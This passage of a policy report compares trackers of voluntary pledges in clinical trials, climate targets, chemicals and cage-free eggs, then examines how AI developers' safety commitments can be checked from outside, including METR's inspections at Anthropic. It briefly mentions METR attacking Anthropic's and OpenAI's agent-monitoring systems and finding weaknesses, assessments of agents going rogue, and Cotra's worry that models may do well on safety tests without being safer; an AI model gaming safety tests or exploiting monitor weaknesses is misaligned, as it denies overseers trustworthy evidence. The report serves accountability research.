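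The EMA has also begun to publish its own figures every quarter. In November 2026 Bruckner reported that fewer than 10% of due trials had missing results. A trial with late or incomplete results can break the law without being counted as missing, so breaches did not necessarily fall from half to a tenth in six months. A team in Poland is building a public dashboard whose compliance rate differs from the EMA's, perhaps because outsiders cannot see which sponsors have received extensions. Still, the regulator responded to outside evidence within weeks, even though it had the underlying data all along.

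### Private previews, report cards and letters to editors

Three other projects in medical research tried different ways of reporting their findings. The Good Pharma Scorecard rates drug companies on how openly they share trial results and data. Its makers show each company its score before publication and give it a chance to improve. *Sharing of clinical trial data and results reporting practices among large pharmaceutical companies* (Miller, Ross and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this approach with 12 large companies. At first, three companies fully met the standard for sharing data, and the median score was 63%. After seeing their results, three companies changed their policies, which raised the number fully meeting the standard to four and the median to 80%.

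The advance notice gave companies a reason to act quickly, since they could fix a problem before the public saw it. AI scorecards could easily give the same notice. But the evidence is thin, because there was no comparison group and the improvements were in written policies, which a company can amend in a few weeks without sharing any more data.

Franzen and colleagues also contacted the people responsible for trials, but did not make their report cards public. In 2022 they sent the cards to 92 investigators at Berlin's university hospital, covering 155 trials that had ended between 2014 and 2017. Each card showed whether the investigators had registered the trial in time, posted a summary of its results and published an article that anyone could read. It also included instructions for fixing whatever was missing. The team sent three follow-up emails over the next 11 weeks.

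A year later, investigators had added a link to a published article for six trials, and one of those six also had newly posted results. Most of the 37 survey respondents liked the information sheet that came with the cards, but only about half agreed that the cards helped them improve their own trial. Investigators complained of unclear rules, slow procedures and a lack of time. Some of the trials had ended eight years earlier, which made the work harder. Almost none of the investigators posted results even though they had received personal feedback and instructions, so a lack of awareness was evidently not the main obstacle. The British universities also had old trials, but their managers faced a deadline and a possible public hearing.

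The COMPare project went further than the trackers by checking the content of published articles. Before a trial starts, its researchers are supposed to state which outcomes they will measure, so that they cannot pick the most favourable ones afterwards. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues compared these plans with the articles on 67 trials in five leading medical journals (*COMPare*, 2019). They found that 58 articles had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. They sent the journal a correction letter each time and posted their assessments online.

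The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, with a median delay of 99 days. Some journals published every letter they received, and others published none. All five had voluntarily endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to account for such changes, so the standard is closer to a voluntary AI commitment than the legal duty to post results is. When COMPare pointed out breaches, some editors misunderstood the standard or disputed what it required. It is much easier to have that kind of dispute about whether an AI developer's tests met its own safety framework than about whether a trial on a register is overdue.

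## The record of corporate pledge monitors

The law required researchers to post trial results, even where nobody enforced it. Companies have made thousands of public promises about carbon emissions, pollution and farm animals that no law required, so these are closer to AI developers' voluntary commitments. Researchers and campaigners who track such promises have found that companies often stop mentioning them rather than openly break them.

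### Emissions targets that came due in 2020

Many companies report on their climate targets every year to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from businesses. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) used these reports to find out what happened to the targets of 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. They counted a target as met if the company reported meeting it, and as missed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 but had fallen short. If the company had stopped reporting on an unmet target before then, they counted it as having disappeared.

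| What happened to the target | Companies | Share | Issued a press release about the outcome | Outcome covered in the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

For example, when 2020 arrived, the financial statements of Finnair, the Finnish national airline, did not mention its climate target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The company had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

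Some companies drop a target because they have replaced it with a more ambitious one, so a dropped target does not always mean a failure. Jiang and colleagues could check this for companies that had aimed to cut total emissions, rather than emissions per unit of output. By the companies' own figures, 63% of those that dropped such a target would have missed it. If the same was true of all 320 companies that dropped targets, about 200 failed without admitting it, and the real failure rate was about 28% instead of 8.5%. The pandemic is a weak explanation, since only 15% of the targets disappeared in 2020.

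Companies faced little penalty for missing a target. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, trading, environmental ratings, the tone of media coverage or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders, although with only 88 openly missed targets they could have overlooked a modest effect. Yet companies had benefited measurably from announcing their targets, through more favourable media coverage and higher environmental scores from rating agencies.

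The three failures that did reach the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. Headlines about the first two mentioned the missed target, and both companies' shares then did about 4% to 6% worse than expected over the following days. Both also faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are weak evidence, because other news may have moved the shares, but they suggest that investors can respond if they hear about a missed target.

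All three companies had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues found 78 such reports from companies that had missed targets, and only 26 acknowledged the failure. Journalists who rely on admissions will therefore punish only the honest companies. A tracker that records every promise and its deadline can correct this by listing missing results without waiting for companies to admit them.

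Pressure may also encourage companies to drop targets. In countries that required companies to disclose environmental information, 34% of companies let their targets disappear, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it publicly, as the model in the theory section predicts. They also offer a less worrying explanation, that companies elsewhere may exaggerate their successes more. Press attention seems to have had the opposite effect. Companies that received more coverage on greenhouse gases met their targets more often and dropped them less often. These companies may differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

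### Marking lapsed promises in public

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), the best-known monitor of climate pledges, checks whether companies' emissions targets fit the Paris Agreement on climate change. Its partners include CDP and the conservation group WWF. When a company announces that it will set a target, SBTi adds its name to a public list, and the company then has 24 months to submit the target for approval. Until 2023, if a company missed that deadline, SBTi deleted its name without comment, so the list no longer showed that the company had made a commitment.

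In November 2022 SBTi announced that, from 31 January 2023, it would keep late companies on the list and mark them "commitment removed" instead of deleting them. Kaspereit (2025), in *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets*, reconstructed the old lists from copies in the Internet Archive and found that so many companies had been deleted that a researcher using a single later version could miss up to a quarter of those listed at an earlier date.

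The announcement gave companies almost three months to withdraw without being marked, but few seem to have done so. The number of companies that had silently left rose from 68 to 79 in February 2023, a small increase compared with the hundreds that SBTi later marked. Perhaps most managers did not notice the new rule, expected to meet the deadline, or did not think the mark would hurt.

After a six-month grace period, SBTi began removing companies in large numbers, and it had publicly removed 121 by 7 August 2023, according to S&P Global. edie's *Business giants named and shamed for flouting science-based targets pledges* reported that they included Amazon, Panera Bread and Yahoo Japan. SBTi removed many more after a second deadline in early 2024, and Stone's *'Commitment removed'* lists Microsoft, Unilever and Procter & Gamble among them. By September 2024 SBTi had removed 333 commitments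 to near-term targets and 296 to long-term ones, counting only companies that Kaspereit could match to revenue data. The listed companies affected were worth $6.7 trillion, more than a tenth of the value of all the listed companies that had ever joined.

A marked company can clear its record by getting a target approved, but the responses that journalists collected were mostly explanations. Smithfield Foods, a pork producer, told S&P Global that new SBTi requirements for its industry, introduced in September 2022, had made the deadline impossible to meet, and that it remained committed to ambitious climate goals. Kraft Heinz promised in 2021 to set an approved target by 2023, but missed that deadline despite earlier headlines about its missed 2020 target. It told Just Drinks that it was still working with SBTi and planned to publish a net-zero plan later in the year.

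Other companies left SBTi, including the banks Standard Chartered, HSBC, ABN Amro and BNP Paribas, which each withdrew their commitments in 2023. The business press reported similar reasons for all four, such as that an approved target would stop them from financing fossil fuels that the world still needed. An academic told RNZ (2025) that several companies in New Zealand had publicised joining SBTi and then dropped out without announcing it. Kaspereit found that after disappearing from the old list, companies might describe their targets as "science-based" but avoid mentioning SBTi, so readers could not tell that nobody had approved the targets.

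It is hard to tell whether the marks changed behaviour, because SBTi applied the same policy to every late company, which leaves no unmarked group for comparison, and the jumps in the number of removals mostly reflect its deadlines. Growth in new sign-ups stopped between July and November 2023. Companies may have become more careful about promising, though Kaspereit notes that SBTi might have paused additions while it introduced the policy. If the marks did discourage sign-ups, they did no harm by keeping away companies that never meant to set a target, but sincere companies that were uncertain might also have decided not to try.

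The change of policy did clearly improve the record. Anyone can now see which companies let a commitment lapse, without searching old copies of a website. Trackers of AI commitments could easily do the same by keeping withdrawn promises on display, with the date each disappeared.

### How companies react to bad grades

Unlike SBTi, which checks promises that companies choose to make, a rating agency can grade a company that has promised nothing. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied environmental ratings designed to help investors choose responsible companies. Because the agency had expanded its coverage, the researchers could examine how companies responded to their first rating. Companies with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. The difference came mainly from companies in heavily regulated industries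 and those with low-cost ways to improve.

This is encouraging for scorecards, since the raters could not punish anyone. But the regulated companies also had to worry that a bad grade might attract a regulator's attention. The importance of cheap improvements also fits the randomised experiments, where most successes required little of the people being watched.

Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, since a company that had an accidental leak one year will probably look better the next. A later study of the same kind of ratings makes it less certain that a bad grade is what prompts companies to improve. Sharkey and Bromley compared the toxic emissions of companies that the agency began rating between 2001 and 2004 with those of companies that remained unrated. Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters* reports that companies responded to being rated regardless of their grade.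 Perhaps they respond to knowing that someone is watching. Either way, the pollution figures came from the companies themselves, and reported emissions can fall more than actual emissions do.

### The chemical industry polices itself

The closest parallel to an AI safety framework may be Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical companies created in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed after a series of accidents, above all the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. The industry's trade association required its members to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste and emissions but did not specify by how much. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association an annual report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's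 board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner, using Toxics Release Inventory figures for about 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry, so that a large pesticide factory would not be compared with a small soap factory.

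Total emissions across the industry, weighted in this way, fell by nearly half over the period. Members improved greatly too, but no faster than companies that had not joined, and in some analyses more slowly. Someone who looked only at members might therefore have credited the programme with the improvement. The members' slower improvement in some analyses disappeared when King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies, which in effect meant comparing companies with themselves before and after they joined or left. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this check could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

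The programme also tended to attract companies that were dirtier than others in their branch of the industry, as well as larger and better known. King and Lenox suggest that membership could work as a "smoke screen". If outsiders cannot tell how well each company follows the codes, a dirty company gets the same credit for joining as a clean one, and after an accident it can point to its membership as evidence that it took care. King and Lenox acknowledge that members might have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more fully.

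King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plants police one another. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They propose that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who could be regulators, independent certifiers or campaign groups that publicise the facts. An AI scorecard could fill this role only if its graders can find out what developers actually do.

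By 2002, after this criticism, the trade association had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that credits the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. King has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but this is still a plausible example of outsiders changing the rules of a voluntary scheme by showing that it wasn't working. The outsiders needed years of plant-by-plant emissions data, which existed only because a law required companies to publish them.

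Regulators also appear to affect whether a company keeps a promise to police itself. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act. Sites were more likely to keep such promises when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

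The finding about threats is a problem for anyone who hopes to scare companies into behaving well. A company that signs a pledge to get rid of an inspector has achieved its aim once it signs, and may not care much about keeping the pledge.

### Cage-free eggs

Pledges to stop using eggs from caged hens are the most favourable case for tracking voluntary promises. From about 2015, animal welfare groups pressed food companies to make these pledges, and hundreds of American companies promised to switch by 2025 or earlier. Compassion in World Farming, a British charity, tracks companies' progress through EggTrack. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition founded by The Humane League, follows pledges around the world and has reported in recent years that companies had fulfilled about nine in ten of those whose deadlines had passed. McDonald's promised in 2015 to switch its American restaurants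 within ten years and finished about two years early.

Many of these companies signed under threat, so Short and Toffel's finding might lead us to expect a worse record. They may have done better because the threat continued after they signed. The groups that track the pledges also run the campaigns, which can involve protests outside restaurants, petitions, and advertisements that show a company's logo beside pictures of caged hens. If they find that a company has missed its deadline, there is a good chance they will respond with another damaging campaign. The pledges are also simple. Each names a product and a date, so a company can check its purchases against it without scientific expertise.

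Campaign groups supply most of the figures, however. These groups rely heavily on what companies tell them and have reason to show donors that their campaigns succeed. Counting pledges also gives a small café chain as much weight as a national supermarket. Suppose nine small companies that each use a million eggs a year keep their promises, and a supermarket that sells 91 million a year breaks its promise entirely. The fulfilment rate would be 90%, but only 9% of the eggs would be cage-free. Large American supermarkets have in fact generally been slower to keep their pledges than restaurant chains and food manufacturers.

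Government statistics provide a check that does not depend on campaigners. About one in eight American laying hens was cage-free in 2016, and about two in five were by 2024, so egg producers did change how they kept their hens. But California, Massachusetts and several other states passed laws against selling eggs from caged hens during the same period, and it is impossible to tell from the national figures how much of the change was due to the laws and how much to the pledges. Two in five is also far below the share that the companies had collectively promised.

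### Who makes pledges and who keeps them

A high fulfilment rate can also mislead because companies choose whether to pledge. If 50 companies that were going to cut their emissions anyway pledge to do so, and 10 others make the same pledge but do nothing, a monitor will report that 83% of pledges were kept, although the pledges didn't change what any company did.

Climate pledges show signs of this. The companies with 2020 targets were more valuable and had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP. In research that Kaspereit reviews, Freiberg and colleagues found that companies with a history of meeting ambitious targets were more likely to seek SBTi's approval. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies that made commitments cut their emissions slightly afterwards, but had lower emissions to begin with. Berg and colleagues found no evidence of lower emissions after a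 company set an approved target, once they accounted for whether an outside auditor had checked its figures. Companies with audited figures cut their emissions relative to their size by about 3%. This is consistent with what King and Lenox proposed, but it doesn't prove that audits work, because companies that agree to an audit may also be more serious.

Voluntary programmes can also attract worse performers. Responsible Care attracted dirtier companies because membership offered them some protection. A monitor that compared members with non-members at a single point in time would have made the programme look harmful, even though it may have had no effect. Something similar may be happening with climate targets. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental performance. They think this may be because managers had seen companies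 miss their targets without being punished.

So selection probably explains much of the success of the climate pledges, but it explains the success of the cage-free egg pledges less well. Campaigners targeted companies that were still buying eggs from caged hens, and most of those companies would have had little reason to promise a date for switching without that pressure. Campaigners may still have chosen companies they expected to give in.

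Cost is the other obvious difference between kept and abandoned promises. The companies most likely to meet their 2020 emissions targets were in fields that produce relatively little carbon, such as health care, finance and information technology. Companies in the materials and energy industries did worst. Energy companies admitted missing only two targets, but 39% of them let their targets disappear. Cage-free eggs cost more than ordinary ones, but a restaurant chain can pass the extra few cents per meal on to customers. Judged by cost, an AI developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model is among those most likely to be dropped.

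Selection in who signs is less of a problem for the Seoul commitments, because most of the best-known developers signed. But each signatory writes its own safety framework, just as each chemical company set its own targets. A developer can fill its framework with things it already does or was planning to do. A tracker's finding that the developer kept every promise would then show very little about whether the promises or the tracking made any difference.

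## Which AI commitments can be checked from outside

A tracker's operator has to find out whether a developer has kept a promise before pressing it to do so. The teams behind the clinical-trial trackers could look that up in a public register. AI has no such register, so outsiders depend mostly on what developers choose to publish, which is enough to check some promises but almost useless for checking others.

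### Six typical promises

The table covers six kinds of commitment. For each, a tracker's operator can mistakenly clear a company that broke the commitment or accuse one that kept it.

| Promise | What outsiders can see | Who holds the rest of the evidence | How a tracker could wrongly clear a company | How a tracker could wrongly accuse a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by a date | The document, and the day it appeared if somebody archived the page | Almost nobody, since the document is what the company promised | Accepting a draft full of placeholders | Overlooking a framework with an unusual title, or listing a company that never made the promise |
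| Publish a system card at release | The card and the release announcement | The developer, which has the full test results | Accepting a card that leaves out important tests | Counting a small trial as the release |
| Give outside testers early access | Testers' summaries and mentions in system cards | The developer and the testers | Counting a short or restricted test as proper access | Assuming that a tester who published nothing had no access |
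| Secure model weights | General descriptions of security, and news of thefts | The developer's security staff and any auditors | Assuming that no reported theft means good security | Treating justified secrecy as neglect |
| Devote a stated amount of computing power to safety | Announcements and published research | The developer's managers and engineers | Accepting the company's own figure and its own definition of safety work | Concluding from a short list of papers that the company spent too little |
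| Halt at a capability threshold | The written threshold, some test results and any announced pause | The developer and any evaluator working inside it | Assuming that no announcement means no model crossed the threshold | Treating an uncertain test result as a definite crossing |

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check, but a tracker's operator still needs to know which companies made it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, reports that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published framework. Of the three, only Z.ai made the Seoul commitments, under its earlier name, Zhipu. A tracker that listed all three as overdue would be wrong about Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which never made the promise.

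Early access is harder to check because the evidence is incomplete. METR's *Updates* include summaries of its pre-deployment tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, posted in June 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, posted in September. These show that METR had some access, but a model missing from the list may have gone to a different tester. Governments' statements can be too general to help. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. In December the Foreign Office told MPs, in a written answer published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that the country's AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". Both statements can be true, since the answer did not list the models. The refusal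 would break a promise to give that institute access, but not a general promise to use outside testers, because the company could choose others.

Wang and colleagues graded sixteen companies on their White House commitments. The companies averaged 17% on the security of model weights, compared with 53% across all the commitments. Some of them largely do not develop models, so the weight-security commitment hardly applies to them and a low score does not suggest carelessness. Having no known thefts is also weak evidence of good security, because a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place and the developer may never notice.

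A promise to give safety research a percentage of computing power can be ambiguous about which total the percentage applies to. Suppose a developer with 100 units of computing power promises 20% to safety research, then grows to 500 units and still gives safety research 20 units. That is 20% of what it had when it made the promise but 4% of what it has now. An outsider might be able to estimate the total from the developer's data centres, but only the developer knows how it divides that total. The developer also decides whether work that makes a model both safer and more useful counts as safety research.

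The promise to halt matters most and is among the hardest to check. To keep it, the developer has to run the right test, compare the result with its threshold and then stop. The public learned of OpenAI's pause on Astra because OpenAI announced it. When a developer announces nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its model stayed below the threshold or crossed it. Recent rewording has made checking harder. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. To check a pledge with that condition, an outsider would also need to know about the competitors' models.

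Scorecard graders can fill some of these gaps by surveying companies. The institute's survey covers matters such as external testing and the use of models inside the company, and five of the nine companies in its 2026 index replied. The answers are self-reported, however, and a company can be honestly mistaken. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

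### What software can do

Archiving is the simplest job to automate, and it keeps a tracker from losing its evidence. Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove documents from their websites or place them several layers deep. A program that saves dated copies preserves the company's original promise. Trackers can also use the dates of these copies instead of the date printed on a page, which can be wrong, as when Google DeepMind added a framework update to an old blog post.

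However, the first copy saved in the archive shows only that the document existed by then. If the program visits once a week, a system card that came out on the same day as its model could look six days late. With two visits a day, the error would fall to about twelve hours. A failed visit can also look like a deletion, so the program should try again before it reports that a policy has been removed.

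Software can find every difference between two saved versions, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. A new page layout may change hundreds of lines without altering any promises, while replacing "will pause" with "may pause" removes a commitment by changing one word.

A language model can do the first reading. The operator gives it a document and a narrow question, such as whether the framework contains a condition for halting development, and asks for an answer and the exact passage that supports it. An ordinary program then checks that the passage is in the document, which catches invented quotations. Finally, a person reads the passage in context and decides whether the answer is right.

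Wang and colleagues used AI only to search for documents and had people do the scoring, so their study does not estimate how accurately a language model would have graded the same companies. The human scorers sometimes disagreed, and the team wrote more specific criteria in response. Such disagreement makes a model's accuracy harder to measure, because there is not always an agreed score to compare it with.

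An operator can still estimate a language model's errors by having people grade a random sample of documents without seeing the model's answers. The operator then counts how often the model missed a real problem and how often it reported one that wasn't there. Both rates matter because false reports can outnumber correct ones when real problems are rare. In an invented example, a tracker collects 1,000 edits to company policies, of which 20 weaken a commitment. A language model catches 18 of the 20 but also flags 49 (5%) of the 980 harmless edits. If the tracker published all 67 flags automatically, only 18 of its accusations, about one in four, would be correct.

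A person who checks the 67 flags can remove most of the false accusations by reading 67 edits instead of 1,000, but won't find the two edits that the model missed. To find out how often the model misses edits, somebody also has to read a sample of the ones it passed.

Many of the best language models come from the companies a tracker would be grading. The tracker's operator could reduce this conflict of interest by using models from several developers to read each document and having a person review any cases where the results differ.

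### When does a model count as released?

A computer can check whether a system card is late once the tracker's operator has decided which date counts as the model's release. It subtracts that date from the card's date and reports the card as late if the gap exceeds a set limit. The operator has to choose because AI developers often introduce a model in stages, and the result depends on which stage counts as the release. The trial trackers work in much the same way, but the law defines the date from which they count.

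In this invented example, a developer publishes its system card on 1 June:

| What the operator counts as the release | Date | Gap before the card | Verdict with no grace period | Verdict with 30 days' grace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff start using the model in their work | 1 March | 92 days | Late | Late |
| Selected customers get access | 4 May | 28 days | Late | On time |
| Anyone can use it | 1 June | 0 days | On time | On time |

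The developer did the same thing in every row. If its promise covers only public releases, it kept the promise, and a tracker that counts from 1 March wrongly records a breach. But if the aim is to inform people before a risky model does any harm, the card came late, because staff had already been relying on the model for three months.

Some models are never publicly released. According to the newsletter AI/TLDR (2026), Anthropic's August risk report describes an internal system called Model 2 that is more capable than the company's Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release it publicly, so a deadline that runs from public release would never apply to it. Unreleased models can still matter a great deal. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported its staff use its most capable models extensively for research and engineering.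 A tracker that looked only for system cards would also fail to credit Anthropic for disclosing Model 2 in its risk report.

A grace period can also outlast a model's public availability. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public in June 2026, and the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days. Under a rule with 30 days' grace, a developer in that position could publish nothing while the model was public and still not be late. The fairest solution is probably to show the date of each release stage next to the card's date, and to give a verdict only where the company's own wording makes clear which stage counts.

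### What METR saw inside Anthropic

An inspector working inside a company can examine evidence that no archive contains. METR staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR and the research group Redwood Research also found weaknesses in a similar exercise at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

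METR then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety commitments because AI that improves AI could produce dangerous capabilities before a company is prepared for them, and Anthropic's framework contains a threshold for it. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

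The scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out the claim that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. Someone who looked only at public models could still make that claim, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so access to data on unreleased models mattered.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a marked speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration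 by a factor of 1.97.

A tracker's operator with only the public version would reasonably have recorded Anthropic as below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider could therefore have cleared Anthropic on a threshold it may have passed, without misreading the public text.

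METR benefited from its expertise as well as its access. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the same part of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's objections was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions. A well-informed outsider can sometimes find such weaknesses in a published argument, but working out the 1.97 required the private figures.

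### What stayed hidden

Anthropic announced in October that it was giving METR "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), but METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, and METR reached no conclusion on it. That check could have shown how an inspector might verify a promise to devote computing power to safety.

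Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers. The removed material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow research. Readers can see METR's conclusions but have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

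There are reasons to trust METR's findings. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work, although it accepted free use of the company's models, and it had secured the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. But Anthropic decides whether METR comes back, and METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising the redactions, a risk that a watchdog working only from public documents doesn't face.

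Companies sometimes remove less. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A company's research speed is probably a more valuable trade secret than its agents' weaknesses, so a promise that involves research speed may be hard to verify in public even when an inspector has seen the evidence.

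Giving outsiders access also cannot make a vague promise precise. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In its formal review of the July models, METR called this only "plausible". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and their models may have learned to do well on safety tests without being safer. If Cotra is right, developers and evaluators need to agree on what would count as evidence before inspections can settle much.

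In late November, the British House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the full report, including the missing material. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that it could not share the report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day, under the same title, to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. That would let the MPs judge METR's reasoning for themselves, but anyone running a public tracker would still have only the redacted version.

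## How AI developers' scores have moved since tracking began

Several groups grade AI developers on their safety commitments, though outsiders can check only part of what the developers promise. Two of these groups have published grades repeatedly, and scores have gone up and down since 2023. Some of that movement reflects what the developers did, and the rest comes from new questions, newly added companies and changes in who collected the evidence.

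### Early readings

The average score on Wang and colleagues' White House scorecard was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the evidence cutoff at the end of 2024. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, or 23% if we accept a perfect score for Palantir that appears in one of the study's tables but contradicts its text.

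The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act. Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, shows a larger gap: its six members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The two comparisons largely overlap, because six of the seven July signatories belong to the forum. The exception, Inflection, scored only 37%, so signing early does not seem to have helped by itself. The forum publishes guidance on keeping safety commitments, which may have helped its members. But Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, their high scores are weak evidence that making the commitments changed their behavior.

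Some points were also easy to earn. All sixteen companies got credit for reporting what their models can do, which also helps them market those models. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically passed most of the watermarking questions, which raised the average for that commitment to 92%. Other points depended on judgement. Two people scored all 480 items separately and disagreed on 117 before the whole team settled the final scores.

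The Midas Project made another early assessment when the Seoul safety frameworks were due on 10 February 2025. Its press release, published in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), said that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short on some part of the promise. The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker grades the quality of each framework as well as its existence, so the companies that fell short include both those that published nothing and those that published something inadequate.

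A count of frameworks is easier to interpret. All six companies in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) had signed the Seoul commitments, but by late 2024 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had a framework. Meta and xAI have since published theirs. Z.ai had not done so by June 2026, and neither had Mistral, according to the Future of Life Institute. Both were almost 16 months late, even though more than one tracker had listed them. The other companies may well have published more because of the promise and its deadline than because of the tracker.

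### Why average transparency rose and then fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a longer period. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give a developer one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model, such as where the training data came from and how much computing power was used. Developers never promised to make most of these disclosures, so the index measures openness more than whether they keep their commitments. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the latest results with those of the two earlier editions.

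| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Questions | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100 |
| Who compiled the evidence | Researchers | Companies | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

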